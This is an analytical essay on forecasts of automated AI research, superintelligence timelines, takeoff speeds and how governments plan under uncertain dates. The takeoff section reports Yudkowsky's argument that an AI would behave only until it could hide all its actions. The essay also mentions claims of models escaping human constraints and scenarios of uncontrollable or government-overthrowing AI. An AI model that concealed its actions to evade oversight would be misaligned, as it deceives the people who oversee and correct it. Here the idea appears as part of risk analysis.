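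To see how much that could matter, suppose the model gives a 4% chance that the true speedup is at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if that were so, and 10% of the time if the true speedup were smaller. Given METR's report, the chance that the speedup is at least 1.7 is then 0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. Someone who trusted the August model should have doubted METR's figure more than the filter allows for. If they trusted METR's figure instead, they should have doubted the model, and then it's odd to rely on a handful of its most extreme runs for a date in February.

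The forecasters seem to have felt some of this, since they treated their model as having been wrong and looked for reasons, though they reached no firm conclusions. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the SAR came later, because the runs that reach 1.7 by November typically grow even faster than that. Their final judgement, looser than the February median, was that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

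Changing one assumption about research taste can move the TED-AI date by 20 months. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) divides research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which a company can check by running the large experiment. The second is judging whether the thing being measured is what anyone wants, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Model assumes that taste improves by three standard deviations (measured against the spread among human researchers) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin's version gives TED-AI in June 2027 if both skills improve that fast, but in February 2029 if the second improves by only half a standard deviation.

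In Epoch's tests, models chose their own output over better human work, which suggests that the harder skill does lag. The figure of half a standard deviation is still a guess, though, and a delay of twenty months is much shorter than the twenty years some people may have hoped for.

### The record so far

*AI 2027* is the best test of these forecasters because it contains so many specific predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, building each on the one before, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They published it in April 2025 with two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

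In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. By July, with more data, it was nearer 0.75, and in August they gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

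*AI 2027* was more accurate on some details than others. It predicted that the best model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors' model should have produced, and at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Some predictions for 2026 were also wrong, such as that China would have gathered its AI companies into one national project.

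In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027. The scenario came out 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months of events would take 32 months, so the transition would start in December 2027. By the same arithmetic, it would end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the transition to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

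This is a good record for a story that many people took for science fiction. But it covers only the run-up to the claim that made *AI 2027* famous, that AI would automate AI research and progress would then accelerate dramatically. The results for 2025 can't test that claim. The people who made the predictions also graded them, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

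The score for uplift deserves more attention than the average. In February and August it was well behind schedule, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, after METR's assessment, they put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. AI's usefulness to researchers may have jumped that much during 2026. Or perhaps nobody can measure it well enough to tell whether it is ahead or behind, in which case the quantity that now drives the forecasts is one of the least reliable in the exercise.

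Their medians have moved a lot. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the AC. In December 2025 his median for the AC was mid-2032. By April 2026 it was back to mid-2030, and by August it was January 2030. The December delay came mostly from better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which pushed the model's own date back by three to five years. The forecasters say this changed their views more than all the new evidence about AI had.

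The April changes had more to do with events. Newly tested models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster's willingness to revise dates in both directions is a good sign, but a date that moves by two years when someone improves the equations can't be accurate to within a few months.

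Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd also underestimated progress.

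Over a longer span, some of the brain-based predictions look good. In about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, when hardly anyone else was offering dates that early. But AGI in the sense of TED-AI hasn't arrived, so they can't yet claim to have been right. People also tend to remember the old predictions that still look plausible. Moravec used much the same method and wrongly predicted 2010.

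### Other forecasters

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows AI development. He thinks many of the November updates were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

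The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human experts in every field would arrive by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, although the milestone is close to TED-AI. He argues that AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best AI researchers, and that automated research would then fit an enormous amount of progress into one year. He had spent a year and a half arguing that models lacked basic abilities to learn, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still thinks this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs.

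*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

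Forecasting platforms pool the guesses of large numbers of people. At the end of 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus, where users build up a record of accuracy, and Manifold, a prediction market, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. That was well before METR went to Anthropic, so these forecasters expected AGI soon without the November evidence. The combined forecast also depends on how each platform's question defines AGI, and a definition that is easy to meet can make the date look early.

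METR's simpler model, published in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. It leaves out time horizons and treats coding and research taste as one skill. Its date was still close to Lifland's at the time, which is some evidence that the complicated model's early dates didn't result from its complexity.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports on a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo recorded in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even the lower probability warranted a serious plan. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any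 video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities for the same carefully worded event, with the same deadline, differ by a factor of about two and a half. Comparing their headline dates would have hidden most of this agreement. They look thirteen years apart because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil expects full automation in 2040.

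### Why the expert panel is so much later

The LEAP panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is about twenty years later than the dates Patel and the AI Futures Project give. Differences in the milestones they forecast might account for a few of those years.

Timing explains a little more of the difference, because the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment. After seeing this evidence, Sentinel moved its date by about three years and Patel by roughly three to six, which gives a rough idea of its effect. A five-year shift would bring the panel's date down to 2045, still 15 years after 2030.

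Some of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about policy. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its forecasters hadn't settled on this assumption, and some had made it even though the published notes implied the opposite. The panellists, by contrast, were free to account for regulation, a war over Taiwan or a financial crash in their dates.

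Most of the gap probably comes from feedback. Suppose AGI is ten years of progress away at the old pace, and AI has now made progress 1.7 times faster. If the pace stays there, AGI arrives in late 2032. If the pace keeps doubling every year, it arrives in the spring of 2029. If METR was mistaken, or the speedup soon disappears, it arrives around the end of 2036. Forecasters with these three views could agree on everything about today's AI and still differ by more than seven years. The disagreement grows if they also differ about the starting distance. A panellist who thinks AGI is thirty years of ordinary progress away will get a date past 2046 without making any unusual assumptions.

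Most people who build models of an intelligence explosion already thought one plausible enough to be worth modelling. Kokotajlo acknowledges this, and recommends settling whether AGI is possible at all before using a model this detailed. That doesn't make the modellers wrong. Many panellists, for their part, have never worked out how their dates would change if AI started doing the research.

### A forecast that is wide in both directions

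Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an 80% chance that an AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Three months later, evidence emerged of a speedup that had a probability of less than 4% under the underlying model. Together with the two-year changes in the medians, this surprise suggests that the distribution was too narrow, though on its own it could have been bad luck.

A forecaster can widen the range of dates properly by giving a probability to each of several accounts of how AI will develop and adding up the results. Only adding years at the late end isn't enough. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and they concern TED-AI without a deliberate slowdown.

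| Account | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research accelerates, and its gains spread quickly to other fields | 40% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| AI research speeds up, but most fields need years of real-world experience | 35% | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Progress stalls on a problem nobody has solved | 25% | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| All three together | 100% | 30% | 50% | 79% |

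The median arrival date for TED-AI is the end of 2032, but 2032 is not an especially likely year. The chance of arrival is about 15 percentage points a year in 2027 and 2028, 5 points a year from 2029 to 2032, and about 2 points a year after that. Reporting the forecast as "2032, give or take a few years" would leave out the 30% chance that it arrives before 2029 and the 21% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2046.

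The weights can also change quickly. If the first account proves wrong by the end of 2028, the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2032 falls from 50% to about 20%, and the chance by the end of 2046 falls from 79% to about 65%. Evidence from the next two years therefore matters far more for the early dates than for the two-decade forecast.

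## How policy writers use uncertain dates

Governments have to decide what to fund this year, whether superintelligence is two years away or forty. Some policy writers state a probability and argue from it. Others describe several possible futures without saying how likely each is, or look for measures worth taking whatever the date.

### A high probability and little regulation

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is unusually willing to give a number. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He expected general superintelligence in five to ten years, or perhaps a little longer.

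People who agree on the date can still want opposite policies. Despite his forecast, Ball opposes most proposed rules. He thinks an AI is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself, and he expects physical change to take a long time. He also worries that early regulation would lock in a bad arrangement before anybody understands the problem. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the best predictor of people's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find a catastrophic loss of control, and Ball fits that pattern.

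In February 2026 Ball wrote about AI companies automating their own research, this time without giving a probability. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company with 1,000 researchers, 800 of whom look for ways to get more out of the same computing power. He takes the current gain to be about 400% a year, a figure from Dario Amodei. Ten times as many researchers, most of them AIs, might raise it to 4,000%, which Ball thinks unlikely, or to 800%, or only to 480%.

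A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he described the two ends of the range. At the slow end, noticeably better models would come out every month or two instead of every three or four months. At the fast end, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely, and that the uncertainty was the most important fact for policymakers.

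His proposal is to have independent organisations check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises, much as auditors check company accounts. California's law SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans but provides no way to verify that they follow them. When OpenAI released its model GPT-5.3-Codex that month, a campaign group accused it within a day of breaking the law, and people argued about it online because no trusted body existed to settle the matter. Ball doesn't want officials to write technical standards yet, because he doubts they could do it well. He also lists ways his own idea could fail, including checks that become a box-ticking exercise and costs that keep new companies out. (He advises a research institute that works on verification and has a small stake in an AI insurance company.)

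The proposal appeals mainly because it makes sense at either end of his range. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came fairly close to what he had in mind, and the redactions suggest that a verifier would need a firm right to publish.

In February, a member of the AI Futures Project replied under the essay that AI was speeding up research by less than 50% overall. By November, the group was using a figure of 70% for Anthropic. A rule based on the February estimate would have been out of date within nine months.

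### Scenarios without probabilities

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might mean for national security by 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the 2026 report on the workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible futures, from which they choose five.

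| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Humans gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
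| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

The authors didn't assign probabilities to the five scenarios, so the fact that three include superintelligence by 2030 doesn't mean they gave it a 60% chance. They deliberately favoured extreme scenarios, which are harder to deal with and which governments tend to neglect. They think human control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely, at least if one arrives soon, but they included two scenarios that assume it because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it.

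This method suits a group that would never agree on a forecast, because officials can work out what they would do about a rogue superintelligence without first settling whether one is coming. But the responses in the last column conflict. A government that expects a stall should encourage people to use AI more, while one that expects a rogue superintelligence should try to stop its development. A government with a limited budget and limited political capital has to decide how seriously to take each possibility, and the scenarios don't help with that.

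Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the stakes would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This is a good argument for having a plan, but much weaker support for any particular measure, which also has to work, be ready in time and be worth its cost.

### Advice for any date

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks people should stop arguing over whether AI will come early or late and plan for both. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years after the essay's publication in March 2026.

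Ord warns against two common responses to a range this wide. A minister might pick whichever credible date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because some experts find that credible too. Or the minister might wait for the experts to agree, but Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

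Ord wants some people to prepare for AI arriving next year and others to prepare for AI arriving after 2040. Similarly, a sensible town near a volcano would plan an evacuation in case it erupts next year, and build earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years. Slow projects for AI include founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department. These projects should also depend less on today's politics, because by 2035 the leading companies may have changed, China may have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have transformed public opinion about AI.

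Ord uses his own work to show how little a slow project may lose. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If it would otherwise be twice as valuable as the best quick project, it is still 1.6 times as valuable. He also makes one adjustment in favor of earlier work, because few people work on AI safety now and an extra person probably achieves more today than later.

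The advice depends on dates more than it first appears to. Someone who gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years should value the same book at 40% of its original worth, which makes it slightly worse than the quick project. Nearly everyone can accept a mixed portfolio, but deciding how much of it should go to slow work still requires probabilities. Ord thinks governments do too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little about late arrival.

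### What a one-in-three chance is worth

Suppose superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within twenty years, which is roughly the chance that the LEAP panel's answers imply for AGI by the end of 2046. Spread evenly, that is a one-in-sixty chance each year. Suppose also that a government wants an institution to deal with superintelligence, perhaps an international inspectorate, and that building it would take ten years and cost £1 billion.

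If work starts now, the inspectorate will be ready for a superintelligence that arrives in the second decade, but not for one that arrives in the first. The probability of arrival is the same in each decade, 10/60, or about 17%.

The alternative is to wait five years for clearer signs. Suppose, generously, that the signs will then show for certain whether superintelligence will arrive by the original twenty-year deadline, and that the government builds the inspectorate only if it will. The government will have to pay if superintelligence arrives between years five and twenty, a 25% chance (15/60). But the inspectorate won't be ready until year fifteen, so the chance that it is needed and ready in time is only about 8% (5/60).

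| | Start now | Wait five years for clear signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to pay £1 billion | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that the inspectorate is ready in time | 17% | 8% |
| Expected net benefit if being ready is worth £5 billion | −£0.17 billion | £0.17 billion |
| Expected net benefit if being ready is worth £20 billion | £2.3 billion | £1.4 billion |

Starting now is the better choice if being ready is worth more than nine times the cost. A war between AI powers or the loss of human control would do vastly more than £9 billion of damage, so an inspectorate with even a small chance of preventing either would be worth starting now.

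The case for waiting depends on clear, early signs. If they come only three years before superintelligence, a government that waits for them will finish its ten-year project too late. Ball argues in his first essay that most of the public could miss a dramatic acceleration in AI, just as a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300 may not notice much difference. Experts can disagree about the signs too. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see the current use of AI in AI research as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see something more mundane.

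Waiting looks much better if an early start produces the wrong institution. Suppose an inspectorate designed today has only a 50% chance of suiting the AI that eventually arrives, while one designed in five years would certainly suit it. Starting now and waiting then each give about an 8% chance of having a useful inspectorate in time, but waiting costs a quarter as much on average. This is Ball's worry about lock-in, and it seems to be the best argument for delay. A government could partly address it by starting with what any design would need, such as trained inspectors and agreements on access to data centres.

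Because building takes ten years, neither choice would help much if nearly all the risk fell within the next decade. In that case, the money should go to measures that take months.

Finally, the calculation assumes the inspectorate has no value unless superintelligence arrives. If the inspectorate also did £1 billion worth of useful work on ordinary AI, it would pay for itself whatever the date. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer the US government 23 measures meant to be hard to regret. They were responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity would let a later government choose whether to slow AI down, which is valuable when nobody knows the date.

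### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that money and attention for superintelligence would be diverted from problems such as privacy, discrimination and unreliable products. His best example was the set of voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. They applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, so they largely did not cover the harms of products already on sale.

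He also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would make policies with serious drawbacks look reasonable. Licences for training advanced AI could shut out small companies, and tighter chip restrictions could worsen relations with China. If governments treated AI as a matter of national security, they would discuss it in places like the G7 and the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

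O'Shaughnessy thought that AI's recent progress might not last and that claims of imminent superintelligence were speculative. After the results of 2026, policymakers can no longer dismiss the possibility on those grounds. His claim that measures against superintelligence would bring minimal benefits relied on the same doubts, and it fails if there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. His questions about policy have held up better, because limited budgets and closed meetings would be a problem even if superintelligence were certain.

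People who make related arguments today often accept that AI will become very powerful. Ball shares the concern about burdensome rules but puts the probability of superintelligence at 80% or more. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even very capable AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary policy to keep up. On the other side, Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat misuse and loss of control as parts of one agenda, and Ord thinks most governments still do too little about the possibility that superintelligence will arrive early.

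Some measures address both present harms and future risks. Better cyber defences protect hospitals from today's criminals and would also make it harder for a future AI to break into them. Other measures compete for staff time, since a regulator's best engineer can't spend the same week testing a hiring program for bias and a new model for signs of deception. How much preparing for future AI takes away from work on present harms therefore depends heavily on which measures a government picks.

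### What governments said in late 2026

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He said the world could be approaching a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had written to Burnham the day before. The institute judges that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace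 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham's statement gave neither a date for the tipping point nor a probability of reaching it. The plan for a 2027 agreement implies that Burnham thinks there is at least a year to act. If the AI Futures Project is right, companies could have a Superhuman AI Researcher before the G20 reaches any agreement.

A similar warning had appeared in China two weeks earlier in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. The same passage covers deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems, so the author evidently thought both kinds of danger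 could receive attention at once.

This essay has no date or probability either. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the two had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's official record of the meeting adds little detail.

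Governments may have no agreed forecast to publish, and they also have a reason not to name a year. Ord points out that most people interpret a median date as a deadline, so a warning that mentions 2027 may lose credibility in 2028 even if the forecaster thought a later date was more likely.

But leaving out the date makes it hard to tell whether a plan is fast enough. The Qiushi essay says that countries often take years to agree on a single technical standard. A shorter version, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"), recommends building trust through easier subjects first, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring, because rival powers won't agree on everything soon. That order is sensible if superintelligence is fifteen years away, but if it is two years away, negotiators would probably still be working on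 disaster relief when it arrived.

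## What "overnight" and "gradual" mean

Two people can both expect AI to take over gradually when one means over fifty years and the other means over three. They may also be talking about different things, since AI can improve quickly while the economy and the machines around it hardly change. Researchers have proposed several measures of takeoff speed, and the same future can be fast by one and slow by another.

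### Bostrom's three speeds

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three speeds at which AI might go from human-level to superintelligent. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, and is the only kind that is literally overnight. A moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom models the rate at which AI improves as the effort going into it divided by the AI's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracted interest and money, and to rise much faster after "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall. A human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or run on far more chips as soon as somebody bought them. If a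 single missing insight had been holding the AI back, finding it could carry the AI well past human level. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he couldn't rule out a slow one.

Some of these reasons are weaker now. The guide's author objected at the time that developers would use up the easy improvements on the way to human level, and that was largely right. Companies already train models on much of the internet and buy as many chips as they can get.

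The guide also argued that an AI project would probably never supply most of its own effort. Suppose Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. Making the search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

The feedback is much stronger now. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.8 times the old rate, as METR's guess implies, then AI accounts for 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, of the company's current progress. That is close to crossover, although the calculation is rough because neither the people nor the AI would get nearly as far alone. But a leading model still takes about three months to train, so even a company well past crossover couldn't fit many rounds of improvement into a day. A takeoff in minutes or days would need an AI that can improve itself substantially without retraining.

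### Whether the economy would give a warning

To use Bostrom's categories, people have to agree on when AI reached human level and when it became superintelligent. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposed a test based on world output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

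A "slow" takeoff could still be very fast. Doubling output in four years takes average growth of 19% a year. Growth of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40% in successive years would be just enough, and if output then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would still count as slow. Within five years, annual growth would have risen from 5%, a good year for the world economy, to 100%, the highest in history.

Past growth mostly fits Christiano's pattern. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, but the Industrial Revolution is much better documented and didn't break the pattern.

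Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy, so people would see enormous changes before superintelligence arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a very fast takeoff since at least 2008, answered the essay point by point in a discussion published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected economic output to keep growing at perhaps 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Weaker systems would come first, but he denied that their effects would be proportional to their abilities. He compared them to the nuclear piles physicists built before one could sustain a chain reaction, which produced hardly any power. A reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the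 last, but grows if each is 1.001 times as large.

Yudkowsky also gave two reasons why output might stay flat even if AI improved smoothly. The first is regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time is spent on approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds very little. The second is that an AI may hide what it is doing. If it could hide only 95% of its actions, it would have good reason to behave, because people would catch it, but once it was certain of hiding everything, it could misbehave. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour.

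Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees. Chimps have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact, so Yudkowsky thinks a small change in design can unlock a huge range of abilities. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science or technology, whereas companies select AI for usefulness and would pick up easy gains along the way. Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, which could multiply its sales overnight, but only because of that oversight. Christiano's reply seems right, and it makes the chimps weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but it doesn't address the points about regulation and concealment.

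In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander also explains how Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be right about the same events. His example is an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but almost nobody would experience the change as gradual.

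When Alexander wrote in 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test. Even Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Events since then have favoured Christiano on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Christiano thought it likely that investors would put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI before it became superintelligent, while Yudkowsky mildly doubted it. Companies now spend around a trillion dollars a year on AI data centres, so Christiano was right about that. But Yudkowsky had bet on an earlier date than Christiano for AI winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics while world output has kept growing at its usual few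 per cent a year, which so far looks more like Yudkowsky's picture.

### Years of technology per calendar year

World output depends on regulation, wars and consumer habits as well as AI, so Cotra prefers a measure closer to what AI would do. Cotra counts the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past twenty years, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, as one year of progress per calendar year. Cotra then asks how many years of progress these fields would make in each calendar year if, in mid-2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

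Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. In the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly improves. Within months, weeks or even days, that AI then creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. In the slow view, AI also improves itself at an accelerating rate, but this requires robots, chip factories and the rest of the supply chain as well as software. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. In the third view, there is no takeoff, and automated science either speeds up progress modestly or only keeps it from slowing down.

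In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss a century of progress in a decade, which is ten on Cotra's measure.

| Years of progress per calendar year | Physical technology in mid-2031, dated by the old pace | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | 6 months |
| 10 | 2058 | 5 years |
| 100 | 2328 | 50 years |

The last column matters for war and politics. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI gave one country a centuries-long lead in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. If technology advanced by ten years per year, the leader would have a serious military advantage, but a rival with nuclear weapons could probably still deter it.

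The labels also mislead about timing. In the slow picture, robots and factories have to improve before AI can fully automate science, so people outside AI companies would notice large changes sooner. Christiano made the same point in 2018, writing that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact earlier. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because the slow curve starts to rise first but reaches its peak later. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson, who built one of the older forecasting models, dislikes the terms partly because even a "slow" takeoff can be fast.

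The length of a takeoff also depends on which milestone marks its start. Suppose an AI good enough for most office work arrives in 2027, TED-AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. Takeoff lasts four years if the first of these counts as AGI, but only one if AGI means TED-AI. Cotra suspects that people with the earliest dates for AGI tend to use a less demanding definition, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

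### A twenty-year route to takeoff

Automating AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Vladimir Nesov describes how two decades could separate them (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Today's models think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people and can produce a new idea in seconds, but they acquire deep new skills only when a company builds the next model, which takes weeks to months. Important inventions usually build on earlier ones, so a model that can't absorb its own discoveries can't get far ahead of human knowledge, however clever it is.

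Replacing the human researchers wouldn't speed up the cycle much, since a lot of the delay comes from waiting for models to finish training. Smaller models would train faster, but Nesov thinks they would be too weak to do the research. Making the cycle a thousand times faster would therefore take about a thousand times as much computing power. He estimates that training the largest model of 2031 will use chips that draw 10 gigawatts. A thousand times that is 10 terawatts, roughly three times the electricity the world uses today.

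Nesov expects growth in computing power to slow from about 2032. Transistors have almost stopped shrinking, and manufacturers can't quickly make more of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The thousandfold increase would then require a vastly larger industry, which robots build in his scenario.

| Step | Time needed | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research but still learns slowly | – | 2028–2032 |
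| AI makes robots useful for nearly every kind of work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Factories convert to making robots, until automated industry can build as much computing power as human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Automated industry doubles every year | About 10 years | 2044–2050 |

Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024. A breakthrough that would have needed a century of training cycles would then take about five weeks, and superintelligence would soon follow.

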